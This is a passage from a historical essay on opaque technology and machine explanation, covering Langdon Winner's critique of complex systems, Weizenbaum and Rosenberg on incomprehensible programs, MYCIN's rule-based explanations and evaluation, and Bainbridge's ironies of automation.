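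Winner thought that people who live with both kinds of complexity have to take many things on faith, and he called their way of understanding "basically religious rather than scientific". This is too strong, because he also said that people are aware that the major components of their systems usually work, and that is evidence. Passengers who board a plane because planes seldom crash are reasoning from a record, as Ashby's engineer did with his sealed box. Philosophers have since worked out in more detail when it is reasonable to rely on experts. The comparison with religion fits better where people have no record to go on. The Finnish applicant, for example, could not find out how often such scores were right.

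Winner also compared the members of a technological society to a newborn child, who at first cannot make sense of what it sees and hears. The child learns to do so by trial and error, but adults never come to understand the systems around them, and learn to stay within the few things they can manage. Most adults apply for only a few mortgages, so they have much less chance to learn by trial and error than Ashby's child had with a door handle.

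### How people lose control of large systems

Winner argued that ignorance on this scale deprives people of agency, the ability to direct the systems they live with and to answer for what those systems do. He illustrated this with cases from modern warfare. He acknowledged that these were exceptions, but thought they had happened often enough to show that the foundations were less reliable than people had hoped.

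In the summer of 1966 the United States was bombing North Vietnam to cut off supplies to the war in the South and to break the enemy's will to fight. An evaluation by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation working for the Pentagon, found that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war and had strengthened popular support for the government in the North. The military had good figures for the bridges, roads and railway tracks it had destroyed, but it assessed the bombing and the war in the South separately, so nobody systematically examined whether one was affecting the other. The analysts found no firm basis for saying that any feasible level of effort would succeed. They then recommended an electronic barrier across the demilitarised zone, which they expected the North Vietnamese to overcome eventually as well.

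Winner's next case is the German army's railway timetables. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the general mobilisation that started the Schlieffen plan for a war on two fronts. Each of the army's forty corps needed about 6,000 railway cars, and the schedule specified how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Later that day, word came from London that Britain might keep France neutral, and the Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke replied that nobody could now alter the arrangements, which had taken a year to complete.

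Winner took this story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who also pointed to evidence that the army could have halted the plan. He thought this would have been no comfort to the Kaiser, who knew only how to start the mechanism. But if the army could have stopped, the Kaiser was defeated by his inability to check Moltke's word rather than by the complexity of the timetable. An independent railway expert would have helped him more than understanding the timetable himself. The case supports having someone outside the chain of command who understands the system, which is a much smaller demand than having everyone understand it.

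Winner's examples about responsibility are less convincing as examples of opacity. Adolf Eichmann argued at his 1961 trial in Jerusalem that he had been a small cog who kept the trains running. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers made a similar plea about the massacre at My Lai, and Calley's superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field. Winner observed that both closeness and distance had become excuses, so that everyone was safe "except the victims". But Eichmann's and Calley's defences depended on obedience. Neither man lacked an explanation of what the system was doing, since Eichmann knew where the trains were going and Calley was in the village.

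"Plausible deniability" is a better example. Officials arrange in advance not to receive damaging information, so they can later protect themselves by saying truthfully that they did not know. A lender that never asks what goes into the credit scores it buys might hope for similar protection, though the Finnish lender got none.

Winner also worried about automated weapons. He quoted *The Air War in Indochina*, a 1972 study edited by Raphael Littauer and Norman Uphoff, on a seismic sensor that cannot distinguish a truck full of arms from a school bus. The operator who interprets its signals sits in a trailer hundreds of miles away. A retired general had noticed in war games that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were more willing to call for enormous firepower. Winner admitted that he knew of no rigorous research on this, and one general's impression is weak evidence.

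### Is it harmless not to know?

The obvious objection is that nobody needs to understand the systems they depend on. People can use a waste disposal unit without understanding electricity, and fly with United without knowing how an airline is organised. Not having to learn such things frees them for work, travel and leisure on a scale no earlier generation had. Winner stated this objection fairly and even put it more strongly, saying that on this view ignorance is liberating.

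He answered that all this activity hides a passive relationship. People who use modern devices accept the results and have almost no influence over the design, introduction, operation or output of the systems behind them. Consumer campaigners had begun to demand quality, health and safety, but Winner thought they really wanted products so good that nobody would have to care how companies made them. He wrote that wanting access to the "black boxes" that technology produces does not imply wanting access to the inner workings of technology itself.

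Winner answers the objection about understanding with a point about power. If every passenger on a United flight understood how the airline schedules its planes, they would still have no more say over the schedule. But a town council that owns its waterworks can set the price and quality of the water even if no councillor could rebuild a pump. Winner made a similar point about dependence elsewhere in the book. A household depends on the electricity company, but the company would barely be affected by losing one household, and teaching the household about electricity would not change that.

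Winner showed that users lack control, not that ignorance itself does harm. Users could gain more control without learning anything about the mechanism. He was therefore also unfair to the consumer campaigners, who were gaining influence over products without knowing much about factories.

The two questions are still connected, because people who don't know how a system affects them cannot tell what to demand of it. In the Finnish case, the Ombudsman had legal power first, and understanding the system then made that power more useful.

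Winner acknowledged the benefits that the objection describes. In the last chapter he wrote that technology had on the whole served mankind well in health, mobility and material comfort, and added, "I live here too."

### Could better tools restore understanding?

Another objection is that the problem is temporary, because systems theory, artificial intelligence or some new way of organising knowledge will make complex systems intelligible again. Winner replied that he had looked for tools that could do this and found none in practice. Existing tools worked well for particular tasks, but did not unify the fragments of human knowledge or give people a clearer picture of the whole.

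Winner's example was the "general systems theory" of the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who wanted to overcome the division of science into specialties whose members could no longer understand each other. Scientists in each field would build mathematical models of the systems they studied, then compare the models and look for laws that held for all systems, whether physical, biological or social. Bertalanffy later complained that systems theory was itself turning into an academic specialty with its own technical training. Winner concluded that the attempt to overcome specialization had become another example of it.

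Winner's account is reasonable for the tools of 1977, but it doesn't show what later tools will do, and he examined only one failure at length. His standard, a synthesis of all knowledge, was also very high. Someone who wants to know why a lender turned him down needs an explanation of only that decision, which a tool could provide without explaining the rest of society.

His remark about the cure does raise a difficulty for more modest tools. If a program summarises a complicated system in terms that people can follow, they depend on the program as well as the system unless they can check the summary against the system. Whether this is an improvement depends on how faithful the summary is.

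### Can society manage without an overview?

The political scientist Charles Lindblom offered a more ambitious defence of ignorance. He argued that the model of rational decision-making developed by Herbert Simon (one of the creators of the General Problem Solver) and others required more information and intelligence than anyone has. He thought organisations do better to move in small steps from existing policy, and that the person making a decision needs to know only the circumstances of that step. If one agency neglects something important, another will probably be looking after it. Society can then behave sensibly even though no one has an overview.

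Winner asked what was supposed to make all these separate adjustments add up to something good. He thought Lindblom was relying on a version of Adam Smith's invisible hand, which might stop working at some level of complexity or speed of change. His example was the modern city, where one technical improvement after another had produced as many problems as benefits. The question is good, but the example is loose, since Winner did not show that an overall plan would have given cities fewer problems.

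Winner had made a stronger argument in an earlier chapter, although he did not repeat it against Lindblom. Interest groups can defend people only if those people know they have something to defend. The effects of a new technology are often unforeseen and sometimes irreversible, so the groups form after the damage and can ask only for compensation. Winner called this "barndoor closure", after the habit of shutting the door once the horses have gone. Opacity makes this worse, because applicants who don't know that their mother tongue affects their score have no reason to complain.

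Lindblom's defence therefore depends on changes being slow enough to correct and on watchdogs knowing what to look for. He accepted the first condition, writing that some kinds of change are admissible only if they happen slowly. Finnish credit scoring partly supports him, since a watchdog stopped one lender but the problem continued elsewhere.

### Three rules for design

Winner disliked books that end with easy remedies, and he introduced his own as things he could say if he wanted to. They include three rules for people who build technologies:

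- Non-experts should be able to understand a technology immediately from its scale and structure. It should be open, intellectually as well as physically, to the people it is likely to affect.
- A technology should be flexible, so that it does not leave a permanent and rigid mark on people's lives.
- People should judge a technology by how much dependence it creates, and prefer the one that creates less. Winner's reason was that those who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control are not free to change them.

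He also wanted the people who would live with a technology to take part in planning it.

The word "immediately" makes the first rule very demanding. A table of points for credit applicants would meet it, but a neural network would not, and neither would most medicines. The rules can also conflict. Teitelman's PILOT was extremely flexible, which let programmers lose track of what they had made. And a system that people understand doesn't always create less dependence. If every lender in a country used the same simple table of points, applicants could read it easily but would have no alternative to it.

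Winner himself doubted whether anybody could put such rules into practice, and admitted that they had "overtones of utopianism and unreality". Existing technologies occupy the space and use the resources that new ones would need, and no body of knowledge tells people how to build a different kind. He was not convinced by the historian Lewis Mumford's suggestion of a return to small workshops, because the world that supported them had gone. The counterculture of the late 1960s had tried to change society by changing consciousness, but he wrote that its main effect was that members of the management team began to wear bell-bottoms, while the underlying systems stayed as they were.

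### Disconnecting a system in order to learn

Winner made one serious proposal, which he offered as a method of inquiry and not as a solution. People would disconnect a technology for a time to find out what it was doing for them and to them. He called this epistemological Luddism, after epistemology, the study of knowledge, and the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines during the Industrial Revolution.

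In Winner's method, a group agrees to give up a particular device or technique for a limited period. Its members carefully record the needs, habits and discomforts that appear, which Winner expected to resemble an addict's withdrawal. They use this record to work out how their lives had come to depend on the device, then decide whether to reconnect it and on what terms. He suggested trying this with the car, the television and the telephone. An institution such as a school, factory or public agency could do the same with a crucial link in its organisation. He admitted that this would likely cause some kind of chaos, which would itself be useful evidence.

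Winner thought the original Luddites had asked sensible questions about whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work, but he explicitly ruled out smashing machines or endangering anyone's life or safety. He mostly wanted to dismantle the patterns of behaviour that had grown up around machines, rather than the machines themselves.

One of his suggestions is hard to fit within these limits. He wrote that the most significant experiments would require no action, only a refusal to repair systems as they broke down. His list of systems that society was propping up included centralised water supplies, power and sewers, and leaving a sewer broken endangers people. In an earlier chapter he had used the medical term "apraxia" for the way a large technical system can stop or fall into chaos when one important link fails, as in the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast.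 The method is therefore easier to use on things like televisions than on the systems people depend on most.

Winner would take the box away to find out how people behave without it, whereas Ashby's engineer studied how the box itself behaved. The Finnish applicant would not have learned from Winner's method why he lost points. But if the lender had switched off its score for a random sample of applicants and lent to all of them, it would have learned how many of the people it normally rejected would have repaid.

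A short trial can still mislead. Someone who gives up the telephone for a week while everyone else keeps theirs learns more about being cut off than about how a society without telephones would work.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gives the proposal a milder reading in *Epistemological Luddism* (2021). He describes it as a modest test or thought experiment in which someone holds two incompatible worlds in mind at once, such as one with air travel and one without. The clash makes a familiar technology seem open to question. He also quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner recommended disconnecting from some crucial part of the system for a week or a month before planning to rebuild all of society. Winner said that for years he had asked his students to choose a technology they depended on, give it up for one week and write down what happened.

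The interview supports Nordmann's view that the proposal was modest, but lends less support to the view that it was a thought experiment. Winner's students did disconnect something, and in 1977 he wanted such experience as "prime data", which imagination cannot supply. Nordmann also describes the coronavirus pandemic as experimental Luddism on a large scale. The pandemic interrupted many technological habits, but nobody had agreed to it beforehand, and agreement was part of Winner's method.

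In 1977 Winner knew of no epistemological Luddites, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman on occasion. The idea has since found some supporters. *Epistemological Luddism* (Lachney and Dotson, 2018) proposed reviving it for present-day struggles over technology. The Amish come close to practising the last step, deciding whether to connect. According to the *technological somnambulism* entry in the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped glossary, one community installed a single telephone at its centre for emergencies, while the Amish have been among the fastest to adopt solar power because it suits their values. They show that a group can choose deliberately, although it probably helps that they already agree on what they value.

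### Why Winner wrote of sleepwalking

Winner was not a technological determinist, though he is easy to mistake for one. He defined strong determinism by two claims, that a society's technology is the fundamental condition of everything else in it, and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. He thought nobody could prove this, because societies also shape their technologies and no one can isolate a single cause. But he did not want to dismiss the subject, since railways and electrification had obviously shaped modern life. He preferred to speak of "technological drift", in which many innovations interact and carry society towards destinations that nobody chose.

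His best example also comes from Finland. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, whom Winner called by the older name Lapps, began to herd reindeer with snowmobiles instead of skis and dogsleds. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied what followed. The annual roundup became much faster, but the herders no longer spent the winter close to their animals, which became wild again. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines and gave up herding, and a highly equal society quickly divided into winners and losers. Winner wrote that the Skolts in one sense knew exactly what they were doing and in another never knew what hit them.

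Determinism is a poor description of this, because the Skolts chose the snowmobile, though they did not choose or discuss most of what came with it. Winner called this condition somnambulism, or sleepwalking. He compared new technologies to clauses in a constitution and said that modern people were behaving as if the American founders had slept through the convention of 1787. He developed the comparison in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980).

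He returned to the term in a later essay. According to *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a set of university teaching notes on that essay, he rejects determinism because it is too sweeping and ignores the real choices that come up as a technology changes society. A boundary 2 online review of his 1986 book *The Whale and the Reactor* connects the sleepwalking with the habit of treating technology as background, unworthy of serious philosophical attention.

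The choice of word matters because it makes sense to try to wake a sleepwalker, whereas a determinist can only predict what technology will do. It also creates a problem for Winner, who had told Koestler that people fail to understand their surroundings because understanding is impossible, not because they refuse to pay attention. If that is true, waking them will not help. The two positions are consistent only if people can make sensible decisions about a technology without understanding all of it. The delegates of 1787 argued about their constitution before adopting it, even though they did not foresee everything it would do.

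The snowmobile is also a problem for the rule about intelligibility. A herder can quickly learn what a snowmobile does, so it would easily have passed Winner's test for non-experts. But the Skolts needed to know how it would affect their herds and their neighbours, and they could not have learned that from the machine's design. They might have learned some of it from a trial season followed by a collective decision, though the divisions between families took longer to appear.

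### Minsky and Winner compared

There seems to be no record of a debate between Minsky and Winner, so treating them as opponents is a reconstruction. Winner did discuss Minsky once, in the chapter on complexity. The passage he discussed, which he thanked Joseph Weizenbaum for showing him, comes from Minsky's essay "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". Responding to Arthur Samuel's view that computers do only what people instruct them to do, Minsky argued that a programmer may not fully know what will follow, and therefore does not have "full responsibility and credit" for it.

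The mention of responsibility alarmed Winner. He argued that if programmers do not deserve full credit when an incomprehensible program plays brilliant checkers, they cannot bear full blame when one does terrible damage. He suggested that Minsky might be expecting only good results. Minsky did not hold that view by 1984, when his afterword warned about misunderstood wishes and machines that put their own goals first.

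Both of them concluded too quickly that ignorance reduces responsibility. A man who keeps a tiger cannot predict what it will do, and that is a reason to hold him responsible for it. The same could apply to someone who releases a program that nobody understands.

| | Minsky | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Programmers lose track of large programs. Users care only about what a program does. | Everyone is ignorant of most of the systems they depend on, and this goes with having little say in them. |
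| Delegation | A servant that chooses its own methods may carry out a wish in a way nobody intended. | People inside a large system can each disclaim responsibility for what it does. |
| Who must understand | Whoever gives a machine a goal should understand how it will reach that goal. | Non-experts, including anyone the technology is likely to affect. |
| Remedies | Programs that keep records of their own working and examine them later. | Intelligible, flexible technologies that create little dependence, and trial disconnection. |

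Winner and Minsky agreed that people routinely use things without understanding them. Winner called technology a "license to forget" and wrote that the point of any invention is to have the thing and not be bothered with it any more. They differ mainly over which people to consider, since Winner's rule about intelligibility covers people like the Finnish applicant, whom Minsky's remark about users leaves out.

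## The first programs built to explain themselves, 1972 to 1991

Five years after Minsky described programs that had grown beyond their programmers' understanding, his MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that such programs were destroying human responsibility. He had in mind the systems that selected bombing targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's computer war games. Teams had built these systems over many years from whatever techniques worked. By the time officials came to rely on one, most of its programmers had left or moved on to other work, and nobody could follow how it worked any more.

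Weizenbaum thought this left officials making decisions by rules that no one could state. No one could change the rules either, because a large alteration to a program that nobody understands will probably stop it from working at all. He wrote that some operating systems, the programs that run a computer's basic functions, had already reached this point, and that they stayed in use, though nobody liked them, because too many people depended on them.

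Weizenbaum concluded that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". His father used to try to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no author in this sense and contained no theory that anyone could dispute. He did not make the same complaint about Mathlab, a complicated program for applied mathematics, because it rested on explicit theories. Programming errors aside, a user who rejected one of its answers would be rejecting a piece of mathematics, and could argue about that.

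Weizenbaum overstated the point about responsibility. He also accused policy makers of abdicating theirs, which they could do only if they still had it. The one documented accident he cited, a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons in September 1971, does not show that anybody escaped blame. His point about argument was stronger, because a person who thinks a decision is wrong has nothing specific to challenge if no one can say what rule produced it.

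In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum expanded the charge into a chapter on incomprehensible programs. According to a history of the problem in Eurozine, he quoted Minsky's 1967 essay there as a warning. Size was only part of the problem, since his 1987 example, a simulation of the world economy called Globus, had about 10,000 lines of code, a fifth of the length of an average iPhone app in 2013. He said that such systems were products of a history that was no longer available.

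### Rosenberg on reliance and trust

In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis supervised by Weizenbaum, Ronni Rosenberg tried to make the complaint more exact. Rosenberg opened with Winner's passage about people who have to take the systems around them on faith, then argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it, what for, and by what standard they judge it. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

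By this definition, even an enormous program can be comprehensible. Rosenberg's example was MACSYMA, which solved calculus problems. Its users did not know how the code worked, but they could recognise a mistake because they knew the mathematics.

Rosenberg counted the people and procedures around a program as part of the system, so a short program could also belong to an incomprehensible system. When Bank of America computerised its work in the late 1960s, the designers found that no complete set of rules for banking existed. Staff had handled unusual transactions case by case. The designers had to write rules before anyone could program them, which left staff less freedom to consider a customer's circumstances. Someone who read the code would learn the new rules but not how staff had handled unusual transactions before.

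She mainly argued that using such systems forces people to go from relying on them to "unjustified trust". People use a computer because the work is too long or complicated to do by hand, so they can rarely check the output by hand either. Unless they do the work themselves, they have to accept what the computer produces.

There are other choices. A clerk can act on an output while doubting it, and a bank can recalculate a sample of its accounts. A random check of 100 accounts will almost certainly find a fault that affects one account in twenty, but it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one in 10,000. Rosenberg accepted that severe testing could partly justify confidence. Her claim is therefore strongest for rare failures and for systems whose output nobody knows how to check.

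Rosenberg was unimpressed by the remedies computer scientists were offering. Program verification tries to prove that a program does what its specification requires. Structured programming builds programs from a few standard patterns so that other programmers can follow them. She thought such techniques mostly make programs easier to understand but leave the decisions behind them as obscure as before. A proof could show that Bank of America's program applied the new rules correctly, but not that they were good rules for a bank. She thought the problem was fundamentally not one for engineers to solve.

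### Buchanan's answer

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan admitted that programs were often too complex for anyone to understand and called this a great shortcoming. But he wrote that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning from the problem to the solution and if users can query its assumptions and methods. In his view, a competent manager would understand the basis for a program's decisions and stay willing to override them, so designers should ask how a program could give managers enough information to accept responsibility for its output.

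This answers the charge that responsibility disappears, but not all of the book's argument. As Buchanan summarised it, Weizenbaum also held that computers should not do work that requires empathy with human problems, and a program that explains itself still has no empathy. Weizenbaum never replied to the review in full. In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) called it "sufficiently deep" to need careful thought, and said he would not find the time.

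Buchanan was already helping to build a program of the kind he described. Stanford researchers had begun MYCIN in 1972 to advise physicians on treating serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the cause. It stored medical knowledge as several hundred rules of the form "if these facts are true, there is evidence for this conclusion", and a separate part of the program applied them.

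The explanations began as a tool for finding faults in the program. Edward Shortliffe, its main author, added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule the program was using, written in the programming language LISP. As the team recalled in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, they realised at their weekly meetings that a physician might find the same rule useful in English. Randall Davis, another member of the team, later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. The team also came to think about explanation as a means of persuasion. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued that experts were more likely to accept a program that could explain its advice.

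### How MYCIN reached and explained a conclusion

Suppose that a laboratory has grown a bacterium from a patient's blood, and that MYCIN contains three rules, simplified here:

- **Rule A:** If the organism is rod-shaped, does not hold a standard violet stain and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.
- **Rule B:** If the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body and entered through the gut, there is evidence of strength 0.5 that it is *Bacteroides*.
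- **Rule C:** If the patient has just had bowel surgery, the organism entered through the gut.

The program starts with its goal, identifying the organism, and searches for rules that conclude something about identity. It finds rules A and B. No rule can supply the facts that A requires, so the program prompts the physician for them. B depends on how the organism entered the body, which rule C can determine, so the program prompts for a fact that C requires, whether the patient has had bowel surgery. Programmers call this backward chaining because the program works back from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it.

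A physician who wonders why the program asked about surgery can type WHY, and the program displays rule C in English. A second WHY displays rule B, which needs C's conclusion, and a third leads to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW works in the opposite direction. If the physician asks how the program concluded that the organism was *Bacteroides*, it lists rules A and B. Asking HOW about the gut then leads to C and to the physician's answer about surgery.

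The strengths are called certainty factors, and each is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that a piece of evidence removes. Rule A removes 60 per cent of the doubt and leaves 0.4. Rule B removes half of that and leaves 0.2. The combined factor is therefore

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The result is the same if the program applies B first. If the certainty that the organism had come through the gut were only 0.8, the program would multiply B's strength by 0.8 to get 0.4, and the combined factor would fall to 0.76.

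A factor of 0.8 means that the evidence has removed four-fifths of the doubt about a conclusion, not that the conclusion is 80 per cent probable. If *Bacteroides* had a 20 per cent chance beforehand, the evidence would raise it to 84 per cent. This figure is approximate, because the formula treats the pieces of evidence as independent. A fever and a high white-cell count are both signs of a severe infection, so a program that adds them separately may count some of the same evidence twice.

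In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team admitted that their attempt to justify the factors by probability theory was flawed. The factors also mixed the likelihood of an infection with the danger of leaving it untreated. A physician who saw 0.8 in an explanation could not tell whether the program had strong evidence for the organism or weaker evidence for something too dangerous to ignore. The team did find that small changes to the factors made little difference to the advice, and that experts needed only four or five levels of strength.

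The program also ignored any conclusion whose factor did not exceed 0.2, to avoid bothering the physician with questions about unlikely possibilities. Two pieces of evidence of strength 0.1 combine to 0.19 and so fall just short. Rule writers sometimes chose their numbers with this threshold in mind, so a factor might partly reflect how the program worked rather than the disease.

### Testing the advice

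*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the best test of the program's advice, which compared it with the advice of physicians. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) recommended drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

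Eight specialists from other institutions then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They did not know who had written each one, or that a computer program had written some of them.

| Source of prescription | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
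|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The statistical test showed that the ten sources were not all equally good, which the student's low score might largely explain. The results support the conclusion that MYCIN did about as well as specialists on these cases, but not that it was better than all of them.

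The evaluators disagreed with one another, so the 65 per cent does not mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin. Four evaluators had chosen the same drug, while the other four wanted to add a second one and marked the program's choice unacceptable. MYCIN was also more selective than the physicians who had treated the patients. Their treatments never missed a treatable cause, but they often achieved this by giving several drugs where one or none would have been enough.

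Ten cases are very few, and the program worked from tidy summaries prepared by other people. The evaluators also saw the prescriptions but not the explanations. The strongest evidence in MYCIN's favour therefore came from treating it as a black box, and does not show whether WHY and HOW helped anybody.

### What physicians said they wanted

Physicians nevertheless said that explanations mattered a great deal. Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 of them for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had registered for a 1980 Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 physicians on the Stanford faculty or affiliated with it, of whom 41 per cent replied. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a medical advice program on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

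The physicians gave their highest average rating, 1.42, to a program's ability to explain its decisions to them. Portability and ease of access followed at 1.14. The requirements that a program never make a wrong diagnosis and never make a mistake in treatment averaged −0.45 and −0.25. On average, these physicians cared more about a program explaining itself than about it never making errors, although their opinions on errors varied widely.

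This makes sense for someone who has to answer for the decision. A physician who can see a program's reasoning may catch a mistake before it affects the patient. If the program is usually right but gives no reasons, the physician has to guess when it is wrong. But the questionnaire let physicians rate every requirement as important, without asking how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

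Respondents who had signed up for a course on medical computing expected better effects from such programs than the others did. But their requirements were much the same, so their presence probably does not account for the ranking. It is not known what the physicians who ignored the questionnaire would have said.

Teach and Shortliffe cited Weizenbaum among the critics who thought computer consultants would degrade human work. The physicians, on average, thought such programs were unlikely to dehumanise medicine. They were more worried that the programs would increase government control over their practices and that patients would blame the computer for errors.

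### Why a trace is not a justification

WHY and HOW produced a trace, a record of the rules that a program used. The trace was faithful, since those rules had led to the advice, but it gave a physician no reason to believe the rules.

William Clancey, who had helped to build the explanation features, analysed this at length in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). He argued that the rules were compressed versions of what experts know about disease, and that people could justify them only by going back to that knowledge. One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. A physician who knows the reason can also tell when to break the rule, for instance if no other drug would save the child's life.

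A trace can mislead someone even when it reports every step correctly. Another of Clancey's examples was a rule that applied to alcoholic patients over the age of 17. The rule's author had put the age condition first so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but someone reading the trace could mistake the condition for a medical claim about adults.

Clancey distinguished three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules left out. Support knowledge is the reason a rule is true, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. Structural knowledge is the classification of diseases and organisms. Strategic knowledge is the plan for investigating a case, including which questions to ask first. MYCIN's developers could attach a written justification to a rule, but the program could not reason with it.

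According to *Major Lessons*, the rules also took the same form whether they expressed a definition, a cause, a statistical correlation or a coincidence at one hospital. Like some of these rules, the points in the Finnish credit score rested only on correlations.

MYCIN performed well without the justifications for its rules, so a program can give good advice without them. People need those justifications when they teach the rules, change them or decide whether an unusual patient is an exception.

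William Swartout, a computer scientist who began this work at MIT, tried to supply the missing reasons by changing how programmers built the program. In his XPLAIN system of 1983, people entered medical facts and general principles of treatment instead of writing the advice rules directly. An automatic programmer derived the advice program from these facts and principles and recorded the derivation, which the system could then use to answer questions.

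Swartout tested this on advice about digitalis, a heart drug. If a physician asked why the program had asked for the patient's blood calcium level, it could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely, so a patient with high calcium needs a smaller dose. A trace would have shown only that the program reduces the dose when calcium is high. Swartout extended the approach in the Explainable Expert Systems project, which he described with Cécile Paris and Johanna Moore in 1991. The project's system stored different kinds of knowledge separately and planned its explanations so that it could respond to follow-up questions.

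This comes close to what Weizenbaum had admired in Mathlab, because a user who rejects the advice can find and dispute the medical claim behind it. As with Mathlab, somebody has to know the theory and write it down first, which is hard in fields where experts work largely from experience. If the medical facts are wrong, the system will produce a clear justification for bad advice.

### Why hospitals never used MYCIN

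The Stanford team had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped developing its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978, before publishing the meningitis results. By their account, this was because of what they had learned about putting such a program into a clinic, not because of the quality of its advice.

A consultation with MYCIN could take half an hour or more, because the physician had to type in answers about the patient one at a time. The program ran on a large shared computer, had no connection to the hospital's records, and covered only a few kinds of infection. Physicians could not interrupt to volunteer an important fact, even when they knew it would make the current line of questions pointless. Yu and colleagues had also left open what the program would cost and who would be legally liable for its advice.

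MYCIN therefore had the feature that physicians ranked first, the ability to explain its advice, and still was not used on the wards. This shows that explaining the advice was not enough, and that a physician with a sick patient also has to find the time to ask for it. Physicians may still have been sincere about wanting explanations, since they never had a practical version of the program to accept or reject.

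The group's next medical program, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer treatment, and its designers paid much more attention to how physicians worked. Curt Langlotz adapted it so that physicians had to enter their own treatment plan before seeing the program's advice, and the program explained only where its advice differed from theirs. This saved them from reading reasons for things they were going to do anyway.

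## How people use automation they cannot question, 1983 to 2026

MYCIN only gave advice, and a physician decided what to do with it. In power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, computers already controlled the process, while a human operator watched and stepped in if something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement requires skills of the operator but takes away the practice that maintains them.

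### The operator's job after automation

Designers who think human operators are unreliable may want to remove them, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which usually includes checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge pointed out that experts who have spent a long time only watching may have become novices, and may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged an adjustment. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel, but there isn't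 time for this in an emergency. Emergencies also require more skill than normal, because they usually involve unusual conditions.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

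Companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the decisions as fast as the computer makes them. He can only judge whether they seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the company considered inadequate.

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in 1983 that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement begins. This is an argument for interpretable models, but only where people have time to use them. Some failures in a nuclear reactor develop within seconds, and she wanted a reliable automatic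 response to these. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skills through a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training also has to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. Bainbridge did not measure how quickly skills fade, so her paper does not show how much practice would be enough.

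### Relying too much or too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation, in which operators choose to switch it on or off, from misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to miss its failures. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help. Abuse is the automation of tasks by designers and managers without enough regard for the effects on the people who work with the system, as in the leftover jobs that Bainbridge described.

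False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a real fault is present in one check in 10,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds in 1 per cent of normal checks. In 10,000 checks it will sound about 101 times, and about 100 of these will be false alarms. An operator who ignores the alarm will nearly always be right, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

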